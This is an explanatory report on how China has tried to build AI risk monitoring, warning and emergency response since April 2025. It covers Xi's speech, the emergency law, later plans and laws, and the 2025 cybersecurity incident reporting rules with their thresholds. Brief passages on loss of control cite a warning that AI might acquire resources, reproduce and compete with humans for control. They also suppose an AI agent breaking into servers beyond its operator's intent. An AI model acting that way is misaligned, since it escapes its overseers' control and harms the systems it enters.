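# Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI in China since 2025

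## What did the Politburo ask for in April 2025, and how does China normally handle emergencies?

Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response for artificial intelligence (AI) became a stated goal of the Chinese leadership in April 2025, when Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, that China must build systems for all three. Regulators already policed chatbot output and network security, and China's general emergency system, built around floods, industrial accidents and epidemics, was about twenty years old. These arrangements were not designed for AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon or AI systems that escape human control. It is easier to confirm that new measures followed Xi's speech than to establish whether they cover these dangers.

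### The study session of 25 April 2025

Xi was speaking at a "collective study session", which is a lecture by an invited expert followed by discussion and a speech from the general secretary. Under Xi, the Politburo has held one on a single policy issue roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, party staff choose the lecturer, shape the text with him and may put him through three rehearsals. One professor who lectured in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare. Sessions therefore seldom produce new ideas. They settle and publicise the leader's view of a topic, and policy sometimes follows. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted the record of a 2019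 session.

The Politburo had studied AI only once before, in October 2018. This time the lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. The public record is a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, which also published an official English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Most of the summary concerns chips, basic research, industrial uses and talent. One of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech deals with risk, and it is two sentences long.

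In the first of those sentences, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as risks and challenges that nobody has met before. The second lists what China should do. It should speed up laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules, and build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系) to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

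The Chinese text is vaguer than its English translations. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from a Washington think tank, prints the original beside an English text. The word for "system", 体系, occurs once, after all three functions, so Xi may have meant one system that does three jobs or three separate systems. CSIS translates it in the singular and CSET in the plural. The first function is ambiguous too. CSET has "technology monitoring", which suggests that the state should watch what AI can do, while Xinhua's English has "technical monitoring", which could mean watching by technical means, as network defenders already do. The rest of the summary doesn't resolve this. It includes no ministry names, deadlines or examples of risks, and, as a summary of a speech, it places no legal duty on any company.

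### How far this went beyond earlier language

The government's 2017 AI development plan already mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, one subsection calls for "an early warning mechanism of AI security monitoring" and another for "solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios". The plan did not connect the two. In 2018 the Politburo used the slogan about safe, reliable and controllable AI. The Chinese word for "safe", 安全, also means "secure", and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from context that party leaders had mostly used the phrase to refer to national security and sovereign control of the technology rather than technical safety.

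The closest forerunner is the national reform resolution that the party leadership adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024. In the English text of that resolution, the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the party promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise is in an item on public security, in the same sentence as cybersecurity and just after passages on emergency command, workplace accidents, food, drugs and biosecurity. Generative AI appears separately, under the governance of cyberspace in the chapter on culture. So the party was already grouping AI safety with accidents and disasters, and generative AI with propaganda and public opinion.

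A study session on 28 February 2025 placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety, and called for preventing harm in advance, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

The April request named specific mechanisms instead of referring to "oversight systems". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called the clause one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document to date. ChinaTalk noticed that it resembled papers that the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, had circulated in Paris that February. One of the association's aims was to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks.

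Specialists disagreed about how significant this was. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short reactions, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the concrete wording as a sign of imminent regulation. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed, noting that the summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or general-purpose AI, and that the lecturer came from an older branch of the field. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the most advanced systems. They also pointed out that ethics guidelines from 2021 and the new national emergency plan referred to similar mechanisms. ChinaTalk added that the oversight system promised in 2024 had not yet produced anything of substance.

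Toner is right that the text identifies no danger, but it does name functions. Outsiders can later check whether those functions exist, which would be hard to do with a slogan about controllability.

### What each function would need

Monitoring has to start with deciding what to look for. Users can see illegal output on their screens, and a hacked server leaves traces on a network. A dangerous capability, meaning a model's ability to cause large-scale harm whether or not anyone has used it, leaves no such trace and has to be found by testing. Before release, the developer may be the only party able to run the test. Monitoring for such capabilities therefore requires access to models, agreed tests and a way to report bad results to the government.

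A warning needs a threshold set in advance, a body with the authority to issue it, and recipients who can act on it. People downstream of a flooding river can move to higher ground, but it is less clear who should do what when warned that a popular AI model has become good at breaking into computers.

Responding to an AI emergency requires a chain of command, legal power over the company concerned and a technical means of stopping the system. A firm that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or modify, cannot switch off copies that other people hold. The preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state think tank CAICT, acknowledges a related problem, that AI safety is harder to test than ordinary network and data security and that traditional management mechanisms suit it poorly.

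### The general emergency system

China's legislature passed an Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. The new version, National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), took effect on 1 November 2024. It defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and requires emergency measures. It divides emergencies into four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" events, meaning threats to public order such as terrorism or mass unrest.

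The law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Xi's three functions correspond to the two middle phases.

Officials use three scales, each with four levels. Severity grades an event as especially major, major, relatively major or general, according to the harm and its extent. Warning levels are based on the expected urgency, course and damage, and run from red, the highest, through orange and yellow to blue. Response levels, numbered from one to four, set how much of the state mobilises. Severity largely decides who is in charge. Provincial authorities lead on events in the top two grades, cities on relatively major ones and counties on general ones. Social security events are graded separately.

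Under a blue or yellow warning, local governments must activate their emergency plans, collect and assess information, and keep the public informed. Under an orange or red warning, they can also put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people and close places at risk. These measures are designed for emergencies in a particular area, where a county or city government announces the start of a warning period. That works for a typhoon but is a poor fit for a chatbot, which has users in every province at once.

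Article 60 of the law could matter a great deal for AI. It obliges any person or organisation that notices an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may occur, to report at once to the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist body. Read literally, that covers a near miss, an event or test result that shows a danger but has not yet caused harm. But the law mentions AI only in Article 56, as a tool for emergency managers, and no provision indicates whether an alarming result in a company's laboratory counts as an abnormal sign. Article 96 allows fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, and up to a million in especially serious cases, for organisations that fail to take preventive measures or leave a known hazard in place, but only if this results in an event of at least relatively major severity. A developer that did not report a near miss would therefore not be fined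 under that article. Separate rules from 2025 set deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

Emergency plans (应急预案) contain much of the practical detail. These official documents set out in advance who does what when an incident of a given severity occurs. Article 28 requires them to cover command and responsibilities, prevention and warning, handling procedures, resources and recovery, and drafters must revise them when drills expose problems. The plans form a hierarchy in which a general plan sets the framework, special plans cover particular types of emergency, and departmental plans cover the work of one ministry. The Peking University Institute of Urban Governance's *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025) says the plans guide both preparation in normal times and rescue during emergencies.

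### One mention of AI in the national plan

On 25 February 2025, two months before Xi's speech, the state news agency published the main contents of a new national general emergency plan, which replaced the 2005 version. The party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan jointly, which the Peking University editors took as a sign of its high rank.

Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* mentions AI safety (人工智能安全) only once, at the end of a long list of things that local authorities and departments should monitor. The list begins with weather and earthquakes and includes epidemics, financial anomalies and network data security. The departments are to share what they learn, spot early signs of an emergency and propose warnings. Concordia AI read the mention as a signal that AI was entering emergency planning. That is a fair reading for monitoring, but the parts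 of the plan that apply after monitoring do not mention AI.

The plan's list of emergency types classes cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents as accidents and has no entry for AI. The plan assigns public order to the Ministry of Public Security, epidemics to the National Health Commission, industrial accidents and natural disasters to the Ministry of Emergency Management, pollution to the environment ministry, and the three kinds of digital incident to the Cyberspace Administration of China, but it names no lead body for AI. Both lists are open-ended, so officials could fit an AI emergency into them, most likely as a digital incident.

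Two clauses written for emergencies of every kind would help in a case that nobody had foreseen. Authorities must report at once any event that might grow into a major or especially major one, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events of low probability and high risk. An AI system out of control would be a natural candidate for both.

### The bodies involved

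The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the party and state body that regulates online content, data and cybersecurity, and it leads on most AI rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the "industry ministry", oversees the technology industry. In December 2024 it set up its own AI standards committee, with a working group on safety and governance. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and security service. Ten days before the April session, its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay that included a passage on the growing safety risks of AI.

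CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, monitors networks and coordinates responses to incidents. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and writes standards and guides, most of which are not binding. It issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) described the framework as a roadmap, or even a wishlist. A second version followed on 15 September 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*), and a third was out by September 2026. The published text of the national plan contains no reference to state security, CNCERT or TC260.

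### Four kinds of event

People use "AI incident" for very different things, and Chinese rules treat them differently. Four need separate names:

- A content incident is one whose harm lies in what an AI system says or shows, such as illegal or false material. China Media Project gives an example that would alarm a Chinese regulator: its staff got a model from the company iFLYTEK to produce invented material about the Tiananmen massacre.
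- A cybersecurity incident, in the 2025 reporting rules, is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on society.
- The discovery of a dangerous capability happens when a test, or an outsider's experiment, shows that a model could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The harm itself may never come.
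- Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

The general emergency system clearly covers cybersecurity incidents and probably covers content incidents, under "information security". Both would go to the CAC. The discovery of a dangerous capability fits the system badly because no harm has occurred yet, so a severity scale based on damage would rate it at zero when a warning would be most useful. Such a discovery could enter the system through the monitoring clause of the national plan or the duty to report abnormal signs.

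Loss of control over AI would easily meet the legal definition of an emergency, and Chinese officials are familiar with the idea. TC260 warned in its 2024 framework that AI might acquire resources by itself, reproduce and compete with humans for control. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator has flagged the risk again. But a real case would probably be reported first as another kind of incident. For example, if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software, tools and accounts, broke into servers that its operator never meant it to touch, the first people to notice would see an intrusion and report a cybersecurity incident.

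## Which later laws and plans took up the instruction?

Xi's speech put no legal duty on anyone, so its practical effect depended on how legislators and ministries used its wording. Between August 2025 and November 2026, all or part of that wording appeared in a cabinet directive, a statute, the national Five-Year Plan and a series of official statements. So far, none of these national texts puts a named body in charge of monitoring, warning and emergency response for AI, and the statute, the only one with the force of law, leaves out two of the three functions.

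### The "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025

The first document to repeat the wording was a set of "opinions" issued by the State Council (2025) in August 2025. It sets out the goals of "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through science, industry, public services and consumer life. The document is mainly about getting people to use AI, but in a passage on safety near the end, the State Council calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in the words Xi had used in April. The passage also lists risks to guard against, such as opaque models, hallucination (a model stating false things as if they were true) and algorithmic discrimination.

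Opinions of this kind are instructions from the State Council, China's cabinet, to provincial governments and ministries. Officials answer to their superiors for carrying them out, but the opinions do not bind companies and carry no fines. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the whole programme, but the State Council gave the emergency system no separate lead body.

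The targets prioritize adoption over monitoring. In the Chinese text of the opinions, the State Council calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no date for the system meant to monitor them and gives provincial officials no comparable target for monitoring.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the smaller body that passes most laws between the legislature's yearly sessions, amended the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment's 14 articles raise fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, widen the law's reach abroad and affirm state support for AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The drafters came from the office of the party's cyberspace commission, the party side of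 the CAC, and from the legislature's legal affairs commission, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* page. Five days before the vote, a spokesman for the legal affairs commission presented the change as a way to strengthen the monitoring and regulation of AI security risks, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025).

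The AI clause is the new Article 20. According to the translation in HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), the state is to support basic theoretical research and research on algorithms, build up data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision, and promote the use of AI. In the second paragraph, the state encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

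The clause imposes a general obligation on state bodies alone. It does not require developers to test a model, share the results or admit inspectors. The law's fines are for breaches of specific duties placed on network operators and others, and Article 20 contains no such duty, so a company cannot breach it. AI services must still meet the duties that apply to any network operator, as they did before the amendment.

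The clause is weaker than the speech in two ways. It includes risk monitoring but doesn't mention early warning or emergency response for AI. The law also already had a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, written for cybersecurity incidents, as CSET's translation of the amended text shows. The drafters could have added AI there, but they put it in the chapter on support and promotion, where most provisions are encouragements.

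The clause may matter more as a legal basis for later rules. The CAC opens its regulations by listing the statutes they implement, and its 2023 rules on generative AI cite the Cybersecurity Law. A future rule on monitoring AI risks can now cite an article on that subject. The clause does not define "risk", so the CAC could read it to include dangerous capabilities, or only the illegal content and network security it already works on. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as part of a shift towards sector-by-sector regulation. If so, the amendment would be as much a substitute for a general AI law as a step towards one.

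### The Five-Year Plan, March 2026

The full NPC adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The previous plan contained one brief reference to innovation in AI safety technology. The new one calls for managing risk over the full life cycle of AI, with frameworks for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". It also calls for strengthening two existing procedures, algorithm registration and security assessments.

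In this translation, the first function has shifted slightly, from monitoring technology to monitoring safety, but the change of one word probably means less than the plan's choice of examples. The only concrete risks in its passages on AI governance are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, all of which Chinese regulators already police. Concordia AI thought it sensible to emphasise general mechanisms over specific risks in a text that has to last five years. That is fair, but it means the plan gives officials no reason to look for a model that can help make a weapon.

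A Five-Year Plan steers officials through budgets and career incentives and places no direct duty on companies. The NPC strengthened the plan's standing at the same session by passing a law on national development planning. Such plans rarely assign tasks to ministries, which usually divide up the work afterwards in documents they may not publish. The plan names no responsible body, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than the same omission would be in a dedicated AI document.

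Other papers from the March session had similar aims. The premier's annual report called for "improving AI governance" for the first time, three months after the party's yearly economic conference had used the same language (China Electronics News, 2026). The NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks but gave no date.

### What each text adds

Outside these main documents, the closest thing to a new institution is a supervision platform for AI that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, proposed in a September 2026 article. The article is not binding, but his ministry has the means to act on it. Local governments have also begun to turn the national language into targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) aims to have a safety governance system and regulatory framework "basically" complete by 2030.

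| Text | Legal force | Commitment on AI risk | Body in charge | Deadline | Repeats or creates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Plus" opinions, State Council, August 2025 | Binds officials | All three functions | None for this task | None | Repeats |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force January 2026 | Statute | Risk monitoring and assessment, safety supervision | "The State" | None | Creates a general state duty, without a body or budget |
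| Five-Year Plan, NPC, March 2026 | Binds officials | All three functions | None named | 2030, when the plan ends | Repeats |
| NDRC report to the NPC, March 2026 | Work programme | Risk prevention and control framework | None named | None | Repeats in looser words |
| Chongqing AI plan, July 2026 | Binds city officials | Safety governance system and regulatory framework | City government | 2030 | Creates a local target |
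| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | None | Supervision platform | None | None | Proposes a new tool |
| NDRC statement, 3 November 2026 | None | Comprehensive law, life-cycle safety standards | None named | None | Promises new rules |

### Is there a comprehensive AI law?

China had not passed an AI law by early November 2026. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills being prepared for the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and referred only to legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Officials later said they were working on a law again, but not when it would be ready.

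Both plans for 2026 keep that phrase. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), which the committee's leaders revised in April, lists 34 bills for discussion during the year, none of them on AI. AI appears in the lowest tier, in the same sentence as farm support and online abuse, among subjects that "relevant parties" should research and draft, with discussion to follow if circumstances allow. The State Council promised in the preface to its own plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. In the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), that plan lists 14 bills for submission and another 28 in preparation, including laws on cybercrime and blood donation, but no AI bill. Both plans leave room for urgent projects, including ones on national security, so the leadership could still bring forward an AI bill without having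 listed it.

After that, officials made such promises more often. A vice-minister of justice said in May that the government would speed up research on comprehensive legislation, according to Huanqiu (2026). On 31 July an NDRC spokesman mentioned an "AI Law" by name and stronger risk monitoring, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. In October a group at Zhejiang University published its own suggested draft.

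On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main structure of a body of AI law. The government would also complete separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the country still had no national law dedicated to AI.

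Much of this restates the preface that the State Council had published in May. The word "basic" is new and suggests a framework law on which other rules would rest. The promise of life-cycle safety standards is also more specific than before, but its effect depends on whether the standards will be mandatory, which Wang did not say. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and TC260's have mostly been recommended. A mandatory standard requiring developers to test models before release would have a much larger effect than another voluntary one.

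People's Daily (2026) reported that the Standing Committee had opened a session the day before Wang spoke. Bills normally go through two or three readings, and the committee meets roughly every two months. Even if the government submitted an AI bill at the next opportunity, it would probably not become law until well into 2027.

### Is there a national emergency plan for AI?

None of the national texts described here announces an emergency plan specifically for AI. The general emergency plan of February 2025 is still the main national plan that refers to AI, and it does so only once. The later texts do not name a commander or define severity levels for AI incidents. Ministries don't publish all of their plans, so an internal AI plan could exist.

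Some indirect evidence suggests that China had no multi-department mechanism for managing AI security emergencies in March 2026. Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, called for one, with regular drills, in a long *People's Daily* article. Concordia AI included the article in its coverage of the March session. Someone with Miao's background would be unlikely to ask for a mechanism that was already running, although he could have been asking for a better version of an existing one.

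The NDRC has been more specific about emergencies when speaking to other countries. Its July 2026 action plan on international AI cooperation, printed in full by Yicai (2026), includes sharing information about cybersecurity threats and cooperating on emergency response. At the November press conference, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world during the year, and asked governments to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and response. Eastmoney (2026) reports that Wang also said a Chinese large model had recently helped handle an international security incident, with good results, but does not identify the incident. Because AI was a tool for the responders in that case, we learn little from it about how China would respond if an AI system were the source of the problem.

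### Does the repetition mean anything?

A sceptic can point out that Xi's 2025 instruction asked for much the same things as the 2017 AI development plan. Several documents have repeated its wording since April 2025, but none has given it a lead agency or a national deadline of its own. Legislators later wrote only the monitoring part into a statute. Chinese officials routinely copy the leader's phrases into their own documents and lose nothing by doing so.

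The better argument for taking the repetition seriously is that Chinese technology rules have often started as vague sentences in party documents. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee published an outline on building a law-based society that called for rules on algorithmic recommendation and deepfakes. The CAC and other ministries had rules binding companies in force on recommendation algorithms by March 2022 and on deepfakes by January 2023, a little over two years after the outline. By that standard, the April 2025 instruction was not yet overdue in December 2026.

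However, I think the precedent supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to. The 2020 outline called for rules on two named technologies, and the CAC already had a mandate over online content, relationships with the platforms and visible output to inspect. The April instruction calls for a working system without naming a technology or danger. For content and ordinary cybersecurity, the CAC can turn the wording into binding rules as it did before, and the Cybersecurity Law clause makes that easier. For dangerous capabilities and loss of control, somebody first has to decide which agency is responsible and what access it gets to developers' models. No text in the chain up to November 2026 settles either question, so a future AI law that named such an agency would be much stronger evidence than another document repeating the three functions.

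## Who must report an AI incident, to whom and how fast?

No national text puts an agency in charge of AI emergencies, but AI companies, like all network operators, must follow China's reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents. If hackers steal the records of a million chatbot users, the company has four hours to tell the provincial office of the CAC. Because of how the rules define an incident, they do not appear to require any report when a company's own test shows that its newest model could help someone build a weapon.

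### What counts as an incident

The main text is the Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents. The CAC issued it on 11 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It has 14 articles, with tight reporting deadlines, and an annex that grades incidents. Unlike the plans and speeches of the same year, the measures bind companies. They mainly settle the procedure for reports that the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already required, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) explains that companies previously had no unified grading criteria and no central channel for reports.

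In its published answers to reporters (2025), the CAC defined a cybersecurity incident as an event that both harms networks and information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause may be human action, an attack, a vulnerability or hidden danger in the network, a defect or fault in software or hardware, force majeure, or something else.

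The CAC gave three reasons for the measures: to limit the damage from incidents, to add detail to the Cybersecurity Law, and to follow the United States, the European Union, Australia and India, which already require reporting. An engineer at CNCERT pointed to persistent hacking groups and frequent data leaks. Neither these explanations nor the measures' articles and annex mention AI.

### Who reports, and to whom

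The duty to report falls on "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services through them. Woo and Chen (2026) point out in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* that the term covers a wide range of companies in every industry, because the Cybersecurity Law defines a network as any system of computers or terminals that processes information according to set rules. It plainly includes AI developers with their own servers and foreign companies operating in China.

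According to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), a firm that outsources its security or maintenance must still report incidents itself, while the contractor tells the firm what it has found and helps with the report. The rule is less clear for a start-up that builds its chatbot on another company's model. The supplier must report incidents on its own systems, but supplying a model may not count as providing "security, operation and maintenance" services, so the start-up may have no right to be told about a fault at the supplier unless its contract gives it one.

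Operators must report only incidents graded relatively major or above. The deadline depends on who they are.

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | Next step for major and especially major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The department that protects that sector, and the police | 1 hour | The department tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
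| Central party or state body, or a unit directly under one | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial CAC | 4 hours | The provincial CAC tells the national CAC within 1 hour and informs other provincial departments |

Critical information infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm national security or public welfare, such as power grids and payment networks. Most AI companies are probably in the last row. But if a grid operator runs an AI system in its control room, an incident there would fall under the one-hour rule.

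The reporting period starts when the operator discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, not when the incident begins. This helps honest companies, but an incident can continue for weeks before any deadline applies if nobody is monitoring the model.

A provincial CAC office is rarely the only recipient of an incident report. Industries with their own rules, such as securities and medicine, require separate reports, sometimes for incidents too small to count under the CAC's measures. Incidents involving state secrets follow a different procedure, according to China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Suspected crimes, which include nearly every hack, must also be reported promptly to the police. Police advice that Xinhua published in October 2026 went further and told companies to report any data leak or intrusion to the local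 police as soon as possible.

The CAC has opened a hotline (12387), a website, an email address, a fax number, and a mini-programme and an account on the messaging service WeChat. The website and email address are on CNCERT's domain. Members of the public may also use these channels, and the measures encourage them to report serious incidents. An outside researcher who found that a chatbot company had lost its users' data could therefore file a report without the company's consent.

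### What goes into the reports

The first report has eight parts. The operator gives its name and describes the affected system, then states the incident's time, place, type and grade, the harm so far and its response so far. For a ransomware attack, it also gives the amount demanded, the payment method and the date. The remaining parts cover how the incident may develop, its likely cause, leads for tracing the attacker, planned measures and requests for help, how well the operator has preserved the scene, and any other relevant information. None of the parts covers which AI model was involved, what it can do or who else has a copy.

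An operator that cannot determine the cause or likely course of an incident in time may send the first two parts and add the rest later. Sources differ on the deadline for the rest. The law firms translate it as "promptly", China Law Library gives 24 hours, and JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, gives 72 hours. JETRO also reproduces the official online form, which includes the 72-hour limit in a note. This probably explains the discrepancy, since the number may come from the form and not from the article itself.

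The operator must send a final report through the same channel within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The report covers the causes, the emergency response, the damage, who was responsible, and what the operator has corrected and learned.

### The grading annex

The annex sets numerical thresholds for the four severity levels, and an incident needs to meet only one of a level's conditions to reach it. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the annex in full.

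| Type of damage | Relatively major | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Its main functions stop | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Important government or news websites go offline | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Personal information leaks | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
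| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Illegal content on a hacked site: time on the home page | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| The same: time on other pages | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| The same: forwarded on social platforms | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| The same: views or clicks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Every threshold is inclusive, so a leak of exactly one million people's records counts. JETRO gives longer outages for the lowest reportable grade (30 minutes for a complete stop and two hours for main functions), but Morgan Lewis, Mayer Brown and DLA Piper (2025) all give the shorter times.

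The annex also covers disruption to daily life, such as water, transport, medical care or shopping. An incident is relatively major if it affects 100,000 people or 30% of a city's population, and especially major if it affects 10 million people or half a province. For the grade between these, Morgan Lewis gives half a city's population or 10 million people. The second figure looks like a translation error because it is the same as the one for especially major incidents. An AI system that crashed a food delivery service in a large city could reach the 100,000-person threshold within minutes.

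Chinese law ranks data by its importance and by the damage a leak would do (Network Data Security Management Regulations, opening articles). Mayer Brown reads the annex as making any theft of "important data" at least a relatively major incident, and any theft of "core data", the highest rank, at least a major one. In Morgan Lewis's translation, the theft must also threaten national security and social stability. A model's trained parameters are data too, so if a thief copies them, the company might have to report the theft because of the economic loss alone, although the "direct" loss would be hard to quantify when the company still has the file.

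The thresholds for illegal content are very low compared with the others. Ten thousand views of a banned article on a hacked website are treated as seriously as the loss of a million people's records. But this part of the annex covers only websites and platforms that someone has attacked and altered. If a hacker changed a chatbot's hidden instructions so that it insulted the party leadership, the incident would probably qualify. If a user got the same insults by wording a question cleverly, it would not, because nobody had altered the service. A separate set of rules covers that case.

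Most of these thresholds depend on the size of a company's audience. JETRO advises Japanese firms in China that they are unlikely to have a reportable incident, since they hold limited amounts of personal and important data. A popular chatbot can reach the same thresholds within hours. A small laboratory with a very capable model and a few thousand users might never reach them, however much harm the model could do if misused.

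### A leak at a chatbot company

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot and is not a critical infrastructure operator. At nine on a Monday morning, an engineer finds that an intruder has copied a database with the names, phone numbers and conversations of three million users.

Three million is between one million and ten million, so the incident is relatively major. The company is in the "everyone else" row, so it has until one in the afternoon to report to the Zhejiang provincial CAC, through the 12387 hotline or one of the other channels. By then it must at least identify itself and the database, describe what happened and when, propose a grade and explain what it has done, such as fixing the vulnerability. It can send its analysis of the cause later. Because the intrusion looks like a crime, the company must also report it to the police. The Personal Information Protection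 Law requires the company to notify the authority responsible for personal information and, in most cases, the users.

The provincial office does not have to alert the national CAC within an hour, because the incident's grade is too low. If the database had held 12 million people's records, the incident would have been major. The company would still have had until one o'clock to report, and the provincial office would then have had to alert the national CAC by two at the latest. A company that counted as critical infrastructure would have had to report by ten in the morning.

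An incident involving 800,000 people's records would normally be classed as general and fall outside the CAC's measures, unless the company had lost five million yuan or the data counted as important. The company would still have duties to the users and the authorities under the personal information law, which sets no minimum incident size. DLA Piper likewise warns that the measures do not remove the duty under other laws to report smaller incidents.

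### Penalties and leniency

The measures set no fines, but an operator that fails to report faces penalties under the three underlying laws, which vary widely in amount. Under Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, quoted in 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), an operator that neglects its protection or incident duties receives a warning and an order to correct the fault, and may also be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the fault, or if its neglect endangers cybersecurity, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, with up to 100,000 yuan for the managers responsible.

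The Cybersecurity Law's maximum fine rose sharply in January 2026. According to JETRO, it is now 10 million yuan for a company and one million for an individual when the consequences are serious, such as a very large leak. The Data Security Law allows fines of up to two million yuan for serious failures to protect data, and regulators can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. Woo and Chen note that fines involving personal information can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. A chatbot company therefore risks a much larger penalty for hiding a leak of conversations than for hiding an outage.

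Reporting an incident late, incompletely or falsely, or concealing it, brings heavier penalties if this leads to serious harm. An operator can receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the damage and reported on time. Officials who mishandle reports are also liable.

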